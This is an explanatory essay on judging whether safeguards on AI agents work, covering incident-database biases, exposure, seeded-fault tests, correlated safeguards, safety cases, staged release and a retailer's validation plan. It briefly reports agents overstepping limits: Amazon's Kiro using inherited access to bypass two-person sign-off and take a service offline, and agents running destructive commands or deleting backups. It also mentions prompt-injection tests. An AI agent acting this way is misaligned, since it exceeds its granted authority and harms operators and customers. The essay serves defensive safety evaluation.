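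Suppose 200 retailers start using order agents. Half keep a human approval step, and each of them saves $20,000 in the first year. The other half drop the step. Of these, 60 save $60,000 each, and 40 have an accident and lose $40,000 each. Their average saving is also $20,000, so dropping the step gained them nothing on average and added a large risk.

The 40 retailers with accidents then switch off their agents and don't talk about it. A consultant who surveys the 160 agents still running will find that retailers without an approval step save three times as much as those with one. The 60 best results will all come from retailers that dropped the step. The survey's figures are correct, but they omit the losses that would have changed the conclusion.

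The consultant could use Wald's method to detect the problem if they knew how many of the original 200 retailers had dropped the approval step. Half of the 200 dropped it, but only 60 of the 160 survivors (37.5%) did. Agents without the step are underrepresented among the survivors, just as engine hits are on returning planes.

Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) explain in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* that a set of successes can show that a feature helps if the set is representative and the reader knows how common the feature is in the whole population. A vendor's case studies will rarely meet either requirement.

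Readers do not seem to correct for this on their own. Lifchits and colleagues showed people five very successful start-ups and asked them to bet on which unnamed founder was more likely to build a billion-dollar company, a college graduate or a dropout. A winning bet paid a dollar. Both main groups saw the same five companies, but one group saw the names of co-founders who had graduated and the other saw the names of co-founders who had dropped out. The analysis included only the 1,317 people who correctly answered questions about the task, including whether the examples were one-sided.

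Of the people who saw graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 32% of those who saw dropouts and 47% of those who saw no examples. A choice between two options can make a small change of mind look large, but at least 78% of each of the two main groups said they were fairly confident or more. Few of them probably knew much about the subject beforehand, and an engineer who knows agent systems well might be harder to sway. Still, people who know that a vendor has picked its examples may be swayed by them anyway.

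### Six filters between a harm and a database

Incident databases collect failures, but they have selection problems too, so they don't fully correct for the bias in success stories. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters that a harm has to pass before it appears in a public database. If each filter lets through only part of what reaches it, the share of harms that appears in the database is the product of the six fractions.

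Suppose two designs for an order agent each carry out 100 million tasks and cause serious harm on one task in 10,000. Design A acts alone, and design B asks an employee to approve its riskier actions. The employees approve almost everything, so the approval step prevents no harm.

| Filter | What has to happen | Failures left, design A | Failures left, design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 10,000 | 10,000 |
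| Detection | Someone notices the harm | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | 7,200 | 2,400 |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and the record survives | 5,400 | 1,800 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 540 | 90 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 270 | 45 |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definitions | 216 | 36 |

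The designs differ at only two of the six filters. When design B causes harm, the company blames the employee who clicked "approve" in 70% of the cases it notices. Under design A, it blames something other than the agent in 10% of cases. The company is also half as likely to make a design B failure public, since that would mean admitting that its own staff let the mistake through. The database therefore has six times as many entries for design A as for design B, and a reader could easily conclude that the approval step prevents five failures in six.

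How a database collects its reports also affects which incidents it includes. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the AI Incident Database relies on volunteers who submit mostly news articles, and 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. The OECD's monitor uses software that groups news stories within a four-day window, so an event that stays in the news longer may get several entries. Both collection methods favour sudden, dramatic harm to people who complain publicly in English. A credit-scoring model that slowly disadvantages people in certain postcodes may never appear in either database.

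### Why counts need exposure

Like news stories about accidents, even a database with no missing reports can't show which design is safer without the exposure, the amount of use during which harm could have occurred. The expected number of entries is a product:

entries = exposure × failure rate × share of failures that reach the database

If design A had carried out 500 million tasks instead of 100 million, it would have had 1,080 entries to design B's 36, still with the same failure rate. A rising count can likewise mean that agents are becoming more dangerous, more people are using them, or journalists have become more interested in them.

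Mengesha and colleagues compared incident reports with estimated failure rates for chatbots rather than agents. They counted a failure when a user in the United States sought support and the chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The researchers estimated that conversations in which users sought this support rose from 4 million to 12 million over the same period, while failures rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The estimated failure rate therefore fell from about 60% to about 33%, even though the number of database entries rose sixfold.

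That fall is less certain than it looks. The researchers estimated the failures by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of poor responses. They took that share from OpenAI's figures for its own models and applied it to every company's chatbots. When they allowed for rough errors in all four estimates, they found a 59% chance that use had grown while the failure rate fell. Even so, the calculation shows that the sixfold increase could be misleading by itself.

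Exposure is harder to estimate when someone causes the harm deliberately, because attackers do not disclose their attempts and failed attacks usually go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in AI-assisted cyberattacks.

### The Agent Incident Registry

General incident databases leave out much of what a team would want to know about an agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 695 incidents from two of them and found that neither records how much autonomy the agent had, whether a human had a chance to stop it, or whether anyone could undo the harm.

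*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) includes more of these details in its 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including existing databases, security advisories, company disclosures, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates, of which 115 were duplicates. Every record needed a source that they could retrieve and a quotation from it that established the event.

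One person assigned or settled the labels, and a second checked all 487 records. The second person could see the existing labels, so the check does not measure how often two people would have agreed independently. The researchers declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents.

The registry distinguishes realised harm, in which a real party suffered a consequence, from a demonstration that harm was possible. It also records how each event became public:

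| How the event became public | Records | Records with realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The main analysis covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system was involved and the agent itself acted. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. That share mostly reflects how many of the records came from researchers who found a flaw before it harmed anyone, so it is not an estimate of how often agent failures cause harm, let alone how often deployments do.

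The largest source is Embrace The Red, the blog where Johann Rehberger published his essay on the normalization of deviance. It accounts for 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involve realised harm. Excluding the blog raises the share of records with realised harm to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. One productive researcher can therefore lower this share by publishing more demonstrations, without making any agent safer.

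### Why 8% against 54% does not show that approval works

The registry also labels each record by the agent's autonomy. In the main group, harm occurred in 8% of the records for approval-gated systems, which require confirmation before an important action, and in 54% of those for fully autonomous systems. A team looking for evidence that human approval prevents harm would find this comparison striking.

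Kumar and colleagues warn against reading it that way, because the two groups of records became public by different routes. Adding up their counts by route shows how much this matters:

| How the events became public | Approval-gated records with realised harm | Fully autonomous records with realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the wild and safety failures | 2 of 2 (100%) | 30 of 33 (91%) |
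| Responsible disclosures and research demonstrations | 0 of 23 (0%) | 2 of 26 (8%) |
| All routes | 2 of 25 (8%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Within each route, approval-gated and fully autonomous systems have similar shares of records involving realised harm. The overall gap arises because 23 of the 25 approval-gated records came from researchers, whose reports almost never involve realised harm, while more than half of the fully autonomous records came from real attacks and accidents, which usually do. When the full catalogue was reweighted so that every level of autonomy had the same mix of routes, the shares were 41% for approval-gated systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones.

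This adjustment doesn't show that approval is useless either, because it gives a lot of weight to just three records. They are the only approval-gated records in the full catalogue that came from real attacks and accidents, and they are too few to show whether approval works.

The counts of harmful events, 2 and 32, are no better as evidence, because the registry doesn't record how much work each kind of system did. If both kinds of failure were equally likely to become public, and fully autonomous agents had done 16 times as much work as approval-gated systems, the two would have had the same rate of harm per task. If they had done 50 times as much, the approval-gated systems would have had about three times the rate of harm. Two records could result from an approval step that stops nine harms in ten, or from a useless one that few companies have installed.

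The labels may also be biased. Kumar and colleagues code each incident by the authority the agent exercised during the event, regardless of its product description. This is a sensible way to describe what happened, but it could hide failures of approval steps. Wang and colleagues describe an incident in December 2025 in which Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. The access let Kiro bypass the two-person sign-off normally required for production changes, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Under Kumar and colleagues' coding, a case like this could count as a failure of an autonomous system, although it is also evidence that an approval step did not work.

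For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show whether any safeguard worked or failed. Kumar and colleagues note that people seldom report safeguards that work.

### What incident records can establish

A single incident can show that a failure is possible, as the PocketOS deletion did, and a collection of incidents can show what a set of tests leaves out. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that an agent's tools return. The registry contains 92 safety failures that involved no attacker, including agents that ran destructive commands or published things nobody had asked them to publish. An agent could pass every InjecAgent test and still fail in these ways. The researchers suggest tests that vary the workload, permissions and recovery conditions without adding hostile content.

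Incident databases and success stories sometimes leave out the organisation around the AI system. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a weapons detector at an American high school that mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun. Armed police came and handcuffed him. A test of the detector alone would have counted one false alarm, but much of the harm came from a procedure that did not require a person to confirm the detection before armed police responded.

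Kumar and colleagues advise against using their counts to decide which gaps in a test set to fix first, since a rare kind of failure may appear in many records if researchers like to study it.

Incident records can also set a lower bound on how often a failure occurs. If a database contains eight verified cases in which a product deleted a customer's live data, and no more than 400,000 customers have used the product, at least one customer in 50,000 has been affected. The vendor could not credibly claim a rate of one in a million. The true rate may be far higher, since unreported cases would only add to the count.

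A bound based on incident database counts is only as reliable as the verification of the entries. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries for 2025 in the OECD's AI incident monitor that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm. After they removed duplicates and articles about general trends, three individual cases were left.

Comparing two databases gives a rough idea of how many incidents both have missed. Wang and colleagues looked at incidents with "agent" in the title and found 20 in one database and 16 in the other, with six in both, for a total of 30 different incidents. The first database contains 6 of the second's 16 incidents. If the two databases were compiled independently, this would suggest that the first contains about 38% of all such incidents. The total would then be about 20 ÷ 0.375, or 53.

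That estimate is probably too low, because both databases rely heavily on the news, so an incident listed in one is more likely to be listed in the other. The calculation also can't count failures that companies kept private, since neither database could have included them. Differences in how the databases word their titles could raise the estimate by hiding some of the overlap.

### Reporting near misses

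Collecting near misses is one way to learn about safeguards that held. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can confidentially report dangerous situations, including those that ended safely, to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Because the reports go to NASA rather than the regulator that licenses pilots, people can describe their own mistakes with less fear of punishment.

A similar system for AI agents would collect a report whenever an approval step stopped a deletion or a command failed only because a table was locked. Suppose the retailer's agent deletes customer records without authorisation twice in a year. The retailer can't tell from those two accidents how often the approval step works. If the near-miss log also contains 38 deletions that the step stopped, it worked in 38 of the 40 known cases where it was needed, or 95%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence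 interval runs from about 83% to 99%. A team that can't wait for 40 real cases can also stage unauthorised deletions to test the step.

The figure is too high if other unauthorised deletions went through unnoticed. A rise in near-miss reports is also hard to interpret, because the agents may have become more dangerous or staff may have become more willing to report. According to Kumar and colleagues, ASRS states that its reports cannot be used to estimate how often events happen in total or to establish a stable trend. Each report is mainly useful for what it shows about how a safeguard works or nearly failed.

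Finding out why an AI agent failed requires more detail than public incident databases usually have. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and the companies using their agents keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agents' tools, and give them to investigators on request. Public reports seldom include an agent's written reasoning or browsing history, partly because these can contain private information. Without them, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the agent misread its instructions, followed hidden ones from an attacker, or never saw an error message.

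### What the law requires

Mengesha and colleagues describe two main reporting duties in the EU's AI Act. Article 73 requires serious incidents involving "high-risk" AI systems to be reported to national authorities. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act's duties take effect in stages, so a company has to check which ones already apply. An agent that edits a retailer's orders would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

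Neither duty would produce a public database. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, note that providers of high-risk systems have to report to the authorities but not to the public. Mengesha and colleagues add that no body has a mandate to combine reports from the two channels, and that the definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would call serious.

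Two US states have passed narrower laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to a few developers of the most advanced models and covers catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties in January 2027. Neither law requires developers to publish their reports. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reporting as of May 2026.

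American securities law requires public disclosure of risks that matter to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies that had provided or used the systems. Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company had not disclosed before the incident or in its next regular filing. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media.

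These duties all apply only when there is harm or a risk to the company, so even perfect compliance would not show how much work the agents had done safely or how many dangerous actions a safeguard had stopped. Regulators could ask companies to report both figures with each serious incident. If an authority knew how many tasks approval-gated and autonomous agents had each carried out, it could compare their rates of harm, which it cannot do with the registry's 8% and 54%. It would still have to adjust for differences in the work, since companies may well give their most dangerous tasks to the agents they supervise most closely.

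## Combining evidence to validate a design

Even a long clean record may include few cases where a safeguard was needed. Suppose the retailer's agent completes 10,000 requests without harm. In four of them it tried to delete something it should not have, and a permission limit stopped it each time. The 10,000 clean runs rule out a rate of harm above about 1 in 3,300 requests, at 95% confidence. But a permission limit that misses 53% of harmful deletions would still stop four in a row about 5% of the time, so the team can't rule out a miss rate as high as 53%.

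The team can create more demands by seeding faults, which means deliberately causing harmful events on a copy of the system. If the limit stops all of 300 seeded harmful deletions, the team can rule out miss rates above about 1%. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the same figure for any safety function that acts only on demand.

The seeded tests make the clean record more useful too, because the rate of harm is a product:

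rate of harm = rate of demands × chance that the safeguard misses

To be 95% confident about the product, the team can use a 97.5% limit for each factor. Four demands in 10,000 requests rule out a demand rate above about 1 in 980, and 300 blocked deletions rule out a miss rate above about 1.2%. The upper limit on the rate of harm is then about 1 in 80,000, which is 24 times lower than the limit from the clean runs alone.

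*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) splits expected loss in a similar way, multiplying the chance of a failure by the chance that it becomes harm and by the average size of the loss. Its example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that installed new software in August 2012. A configuration error reactivated old code, which lost the firm $440 million in the 45 minutes before staff stopped it. Better testing might have prevented the error, and an automatic halt after five minutes would have prevented most of the loss even with the error in place. Halving either probability halves the expected loss, so a team can choose whichever is cheaper to reduce.

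A safeguard can block harmless actions, so a team also has to know which blocked actions were real demands, meaning ones that would have caused harm. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that when a car's safety monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the car may not have needed to brake. To find out, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking. This is easier for the retailer, which can replay the blocked command on a copy of the database.

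### Whether seeded faults resemble real ones

The 1% figure depends on the 300 seeded deletions being a fair sample of the deletions the agent will attempt, and they may well not be. The people who write the tests often know about the same dangers as the people who built the safeguard. A deletion the agent was told to attempt may also be easier to recognise than one it wrongly believes is part of a cleanup.

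The variety of tests matters more than their total number. As with the retailer's 40 kinds of request, 300 deletions of only ten kinds may amount to ten tests, which rule out only miss rates above about 26%. The safeguard may also miss kinds of deletion that nobody seeded. If such kinds make up 5% of real demands and the safeguard misses them all, the overall miss rate could be about 6%, and more tests of the familiar kinds would hardly lower that figure.

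The retailer can partly check this by having someone who has not read about its four real demands write the seeded faults, then seeing whether the set includes anything like each of the four. If two of the demands have no counterpart, the seeded faults probably leave out a large share of what the agent does in practice. Incident records and blocked commands from the logs are good sources of other kinds of fault to seed.

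### Safeguards that fail together

Testing each safeguard separately doesn't show how well they work together. Suppose the permission limit and the human reviewer each miss 1% of harmful deletions. If their misses are unrelated, 1 harmful deletion in 10,000 gets past both. If they miss the same deletions, 1 in 100 gets through and the reviewer adds no protection. Separate tests would give the same results in both cases. Shared misses are plausible because both safeguards may rely on the agent's own description of a command, so a deletion labelled "address correction" could get past both.

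Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, analyse a different arrangement, in which every layer has to work because each guards against a different danger. Their example is a care-home robot controlled by a language model. One layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and policies, another checks whether it may act in its current surroundings, and the last controls its movements. The paper gives the layers illustrative success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%, which nobody has measured on a real robot.

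| What the assessor knows or assumes | Chance that all three layers hold |
|---|---|
| Only the three separate success rates | At least 77.0% |
| The separate rates, and that failures are independent | 78.7% |
| Each layer's rate when the earlier layers have held (95%, 94% and 96%) | 85.7% |

The 77% comes from the worst case, in which no two layers fail on the same run, so their failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8% add up to 23%. In the best case, the other two layers fail only on runs where the 90% layer also fails, and the chance that no layer fails is 90%. The separate rates alone cannot narrow this range. The last row does not assume that the layers fail independently, but it requires measuring how each layer performs on the plans that reach it.

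Such figures are hard to get right even in theory. Bensalem and colleagues also give an exact formula based on how often layers fail together, and their illustrative inputs produce 82.6%. Since the 85.7% is supposed to be exact too, the two sets of inputs can't describe the same robot. Another of their formulas gives 83.0%, which they call a lower bound. It is an upper bound, because the formula leaves out runs on which all three layers fail.

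When every layer must hold, shared failures reduce the number of runs on which something fails. But if the layers back each other up, as the retailer's do, harm occurs only when they all fail together. Shared failures are likely if the same language model runs several layers, and Bensalem and colleagues warn that even different models share much of their training data.

The retailer can measure shared misses by testing every safeguard on every seeded deletion, including those that another safeguard has already stopped. If the permission limit misses three of the 300, the team should check whether the reviewer caught those three. Three cases are too few to show how often the reviewer catches what the permission limit misses, so the team should seed many more deletions like them.

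The team also has to run these tests with the agent it intends to use. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, note that estimating how effective a driverless car's safety monitor is requires considering the particular car. A monitor that catches nearly all of one agent's mistakes may miss many of another's if the two agents make different kinds of mistakes.

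### A long record in use

IEC 61508 is an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, including their software. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* explains that makers usually comply by following its development rules, but a product developed another way can qualify as "proven in use" if it has enough operating experience. Cristal Standards (2026) lists the conditions: a stable, documented history in a matching environment, no significant design changes, and every failure recorded and investigated.

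The best argument for this route is that real use produces combinations of events that no tester would think of. It also tests the whole system, including the staff, and can expose a mistake in the reasoning that made the design look safe on paper. Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, recalls reviewing a company's case for the US nuclear regulator. The company wanted to use its software in new power reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure.

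The main objection is that a small change in conditions can make a long record irrelevant. Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”*, imagines a temperature sensor whose software has run for half a million hours without a dangerous failure. The usual calculation gives 99% confidence in a rate below one failure in 100,000 hours. A new customer's plant gets extremely hot for a few hours every day. The old plants rarely got that hot, and when they did, they shut down, which restarted the software. The maker has also switched to new chips that report errors more often in the heat. In the new plant, errors pile up until they overflow a log, and the software fails about once every two weeks.

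Defenders can reply that the sensor never met the conditions for the argument. The new plant's inputs were different, and the log that should have recorded failures was the part that failed. Ladkin and Littlewood would require future inputs to have exactly the same distribution as past ones, every failure to be detected, and nothing to carry over from one demand to the next. An agent that keeps notes between requests breaks the last condition unless the team clears those notes.

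Few agent deployments could meet all of these conditions, so an agent's track record supports only narrow claims, such as that the same version of the retailer's agent can keep correcting addresses without frequent faults.

Bishop (2016) gives a more optimistic reply in *Software Safety Requirements according to IEC 61508*. The initial failure rate has little effect on long-run safety if the wider system has a fallback that prevents disaster, the software has few dangerous faults, and engineers usually fix the ones they find. This argument may suit a sensor that stays in service for decades, but it is less reassuring for an agent whose model changes every few months, since each change can add new faults.

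### Tests designed to make a bad design fail

A team can try to provoke a fault rather than wait for it to appear. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a moderately critical program whose developer had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured the assessors that it had none. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Years of ordinary use with GPS available might never have revealed the dependence.

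That is the strongest argument for using demanding tests. In an afternoon, the retailer could delete a table from a copy of its database and try to restore it from the backup. If the backup is empty, the retailer will have learned more about its control design than it did from 600 closed requests.

But testers can provoke only the failures they have thought of. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into a hidden maintenance mode. The maintainers know the combination, but a customer assessing the software may not, and it may be missing from both the customer's tests and the operating history.

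Testers can work from a list of assumptions as well as a list of known dangers. The assessors with the jammer tested the claim that the program didn't depend on GPS, so they did not have to know how it might. The retailer could likewise list every assumption behind its design, such as that the agent has no other credentials, and try to prove each one false. The list will still miss some assumptions, so the design also needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on predicting the danger, such as a backup that the agent's credentials don't give access to.

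### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones, gives the evidence for each, and records the remaining doubts. The retailer's main claim might be that the agent will not permanently destroy order data. The smaller claims would be that the agent rarely tries to delete the data, that the permission limit stops it when it does, and that staff can restore any data that is still deleted.

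No single kind of evidence covers all three, which is the strongest argument for a safety case. In a safety case, a reader can see which evidence supports which claim and can dispute one step without rejecting the whole argument. Britain's nuclear regulator similarly asks for an argument with two "legs", as Bishop and colleagues describe it. One is the quality of the system's development, and the other is independent measures to build confidence, including statistical testing. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for self-driving vehicles, is meant to turn evidence such as tests and field data into stated levels of confidence for separate driving situations, because a vehicle may be reliable in some and not in others.

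The obvious objection is that the authors choose the evidence and usually want approval. A tidy diagram can also make weak evidence look strong, and several pieces of evidence may depend on one false assumption. For example, if the retailer runs all its tests on a copy of the database with different permissions from the live one, fifty successful tests share the same flaw.

Supporters of safety cases can answer that a team without one has the same biases and assumptions, but outsiders can't see them. Assurance 2.0, which Salako and Muhammad describe, requires a team to explicitly address "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false. This helps only if someone outside the team looks for more defeaters and has the authority to reject the case. A safety case adds no evidence, but it is the best place to record that ordinary use covers the frequent faults, that seeded tests cover some of the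 rare ones, and that nothing yet covers the rest.

### Staged release

Many organisations start a new system on a small scale and expand it if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping", because a little initial confidence justifies a little use, which builds confidence for more use. They also show how to calculate the "confidence horizon", which is how much longer the system can run before the chance of a mishap exceeds the highest risk the organisation will accept.

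Suppose the retailer's engineer is again 75% confident that the agent causes a serious failure at most once in 50,000 requests. The retailer will accept a 5% chance of a serious failure in each stage. Using the least favourable prior that fits her beliefs, the horizons are:

| Clean requests so far | Largest next stage with at most a 5% risk |
|---|---|
| 600 | About 310 requests |
| 3,000 | About 1,000 requests |
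| 10,000 | About 1,700 requests |
| 30,000 | About 2,200 requests |

Before any requests have run cleanly, even a stage of one request is too risky, because the remaining 25% probability could belong to a design that fails immediately. The first few hundred requests should run on a copy, where a failure does no harm. However long the clean record gets, the horizon can't exceed about 2,560 requests, because she still considers a failure rate of 1 in 50,000 possible. To go further, she would need stronger evidence about the design itself.

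The horizon is a number of requests, so a growing deployment reaches it sooner. At 600 requests a month, 1,000 requests take about seven weeks. If the retailer triples the agent's workload, they take just over two weeks.

Staged release limits the risk in each stage but does not remove it. Ten stages, each with a 5% risk of a serious failure, could add up to a 40% chance of at least one. Customers bear much of that risk while the company's confidence is lowest. A stage without a serious failure should therefore not automatically justify the next one. Each stage should also have to support the safety case, for example by showing that the requests matched those in the tests and that staff investigated every blocked action. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) takes this approach, in which staff continue to check the claims after release and may relax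 restrictions as confidence grows.

### What the team has to record about a failure

When a stage does include a failure, the right response depends on the type of failure. Salako and Muhammad studied a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a danger. They compared assessors who knew the type of each failure with assessors who knew only the number of failures.

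Leaving out the type of failure made no difference until a failure occurred, when it made a very large difference. In one calculation, an assessor who knew only that a failure had occurred needed roughly ten billion further successes to regain 95% confidence, while an assessor who also knew its type needed about 1,000 times as many. With weaker prior beliefs, the better-informed assessor could never regain that confidence.

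The assessor's beliefs may allow that a good monitor almost never makes one of the two kinds of mistake. A mistake of that kind is then strong evidence that the monitor is not good. An assessor who sees only the total number of mistakes can't tell that one of them was of that kind, so even a cautious method applied to the total can give an answer that is far too optimistic.

The retailer could easily make this error. "One failure in 10,000 requests" may mean a misspelled street, which a sound design will sometimes produce, or a deleted table, which a design with a working permission limit should almost never allow. The retailer's log should record each failure's type, the agent's version, the kind of request and the inputs. If the type is unknown, the team can calculate its confidence for each possible type and use the lowest result.

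### Evidence after a new model, prompt or tool

Salako and Muhammad limit their results to periods without significant changes to the software or its surroundings. Agents change often, so a team that discarded all its evidence after each change would never have much. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) examines when an old version's record of safe operation can count as evidence for a new version.

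The most favourable case is a change that should leave the system at least as safe as before, however safe it was. One example is adding an independent monitor that can only stop dangerous actions, because the new system should fail only where the old one would have. The assessor still has to allow for mistakes in that analysis. If the retailer is 95% sure that such a change did no harm, a long enough record for the old version can bring the retailer's confidence in the new one close to 95% before the new version handles any requests.

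The old system's record is weaker evidence for the new system when the new component is only usually better than the one it replaces. In one example, confidence in the new system rises until the old one has handled about 500 million demands without failing, then falls. The longer the old system runs without failing, the more likely it is to be exceptionally safe, and its replacement may not match that even if it is safer than most ordinary systems.

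A new language model is usually a replacement of this kind, and a reworded prompt can also change what the agent tries to do. Some evidence still survives, because different safeguards depend on the agent to different degrees:

| Change at the retailer | Evidence that mostly survives | Evidence to collect again |
|---|---|---|
| New model or prompt | Tests of the permission limit and the backup | How often the agent attempts harmful actions, and how well reviewers and monitors catch them |
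| New tool | Tests of the backup, if the tool can't reach it | Which actions the agent's permissions allow, and how the new tool works with the old ones |
| Extra block on deletions | Most of the earlier record | Whether the block works, and whether it stops legitimate requests |

The permission limit applies the same rule whichever model sends the command. A human reviewer might respond differently if the new model writes more convincing explanations. Bensalem and colleagues agree that an architecture can still work after the model changes, but the success rates of its layers need to be measured again.

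### A validation plan for the retailer

Suppose the retailer starts again without access to payments. It limits the agent's credentials to changing one order at a time, sends every deletion to a human, and stores backups where those credentials can't reach them. Before any testing, it writes this plan and gives a dated copy to a manager outside the team:

| Part of the plan | What the retailer commits to |
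|---|---|
| Claim | This version of the agent, doing its three current jobs, will not cause a loss of order data that staff can't restore within four hours |
| Tolerated failure rate | At most a 1% chance a year |
| Test of the agent | 3,000 past requests on a copy of the database, with no attempt at a harmful deletion |
| Test of the permission limit | 300 different harmful deletions, all blocked |
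| Test of the backup | 60 deletions with the permission limit switched off, each followed by a successful restore |
| Stopping rule | Every test runs to its full length unless it fails; one failure rejects the design; at most one new attempt after a redesign, with new test cases |
| First live stage | 1,000 requests, then a review |
| Withdrawal | The manager outside the team switches the agent off if any of the conditions below occurs |

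At 600 requests a month, a 1% chance a year is about 1 failure in 720,000 requests. The retailer would need about 300 years of clean running to show this from the record alone. The three tests can do it in weeks because they measure the steps separately:

rate of permanent loss = rate of harmful attempts × chance that the limit misses one × chance that the restore then fails

To have 95% confidence in the product of the three factors, the team uses a limit of about 98.3% confidence for each. If the design passes every test, the team can rule out a rate of harmful attempts above about 1 in 730 requests, a miss rate above 1.4%, and a restore failure rate above 6.6%. Multiplying these limits gives an upper limit of about 1 permanent loss in 820,000 requests, just within the tolerated rate.

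The formula holds even if the steps aren't independent, but the tests have to follow the same order as the steps. The backup test therefore starts with a deletion made with the agent's own credentials. Testing a restore while the system is undamaged would not reveal a failure like PocketOS's, in which the same command deleted the data and the backups.

The plan leaves the human reviewers out of the calculation. Reviewers who see a seeded deletion every day will probably be more alert than reviewers who see a real one once a year, so a quick test would overstate how reliably they catch deletions. Their approval is an extra precaution, and the team checks it with a few unannounced test requests each month.

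The 300 deletions must differ in method, table or tool, and ten versions of the same command count as one. They should include routes that technically obey the limit, such as deleting orders one at a time in a loop. The plan also lists the doubts the tests leave open. Real attempts may use a route that nobody tested, customers' requests may change, and the test copy may differ from the live database. For each doubt, the team names a check, such as comparing the permissions on the two databases every week.

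The stopping rule prevents the team from ending a test early because the results look good, or repeating it until the design passes. A second attempt lowers the overall confidence from 95% to 90%. Under this rule, the team will sometimes reject a design that may be safe enough. For example, an agent that attempts a harmful deletion once in 10,000 requests has a 26% chance of doing so at least once in 3,000. The retailer accepts this because an unnecessary redesign costs much less than a lost order table.

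If the 3,000 test requests also produce no other serious failure, the engineer's confidence horizon allows about 1,000 live requests. The plan sets these conditions for withdrawal during that stage and afterwards:

- a harmful action gets past the permission limit, even if staff repair the damage;
- a monthly restore test fails;
- a reviewer approves one of the unannounced test deletions;
- the log has a gap during which the agent could act;
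- the permission limit blocks four or more harmful attempts in 1,000 requests;
- anyone changes the model, prompt, tools or permissions without repeating the tests that the change affects.

Four blocked attempts would do no harm, but they would cast doubt on the calculation. If the agent made harmful attempts at the highest rate consistent with the test results, it would make four or more in 1,000 requests only about 5% of the time. Four attempts would therefore give the retailer good reason to think that live requests lead to harmful attempts more often than the test requests did.

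After a withdrawal, the agent stays off until the manager has reviewed the safety case again. Martyn (2013), in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, proposes a similar rule for critical software, in which an assessor decides after a failure or a change whether the safety case is still valid. If it isn't, the owner has to show safety in some other way or take the system out of service. Access to payments would need its own claim, tolerated rate and tests, because restoring a backup can't bring back money the agent has already sent.
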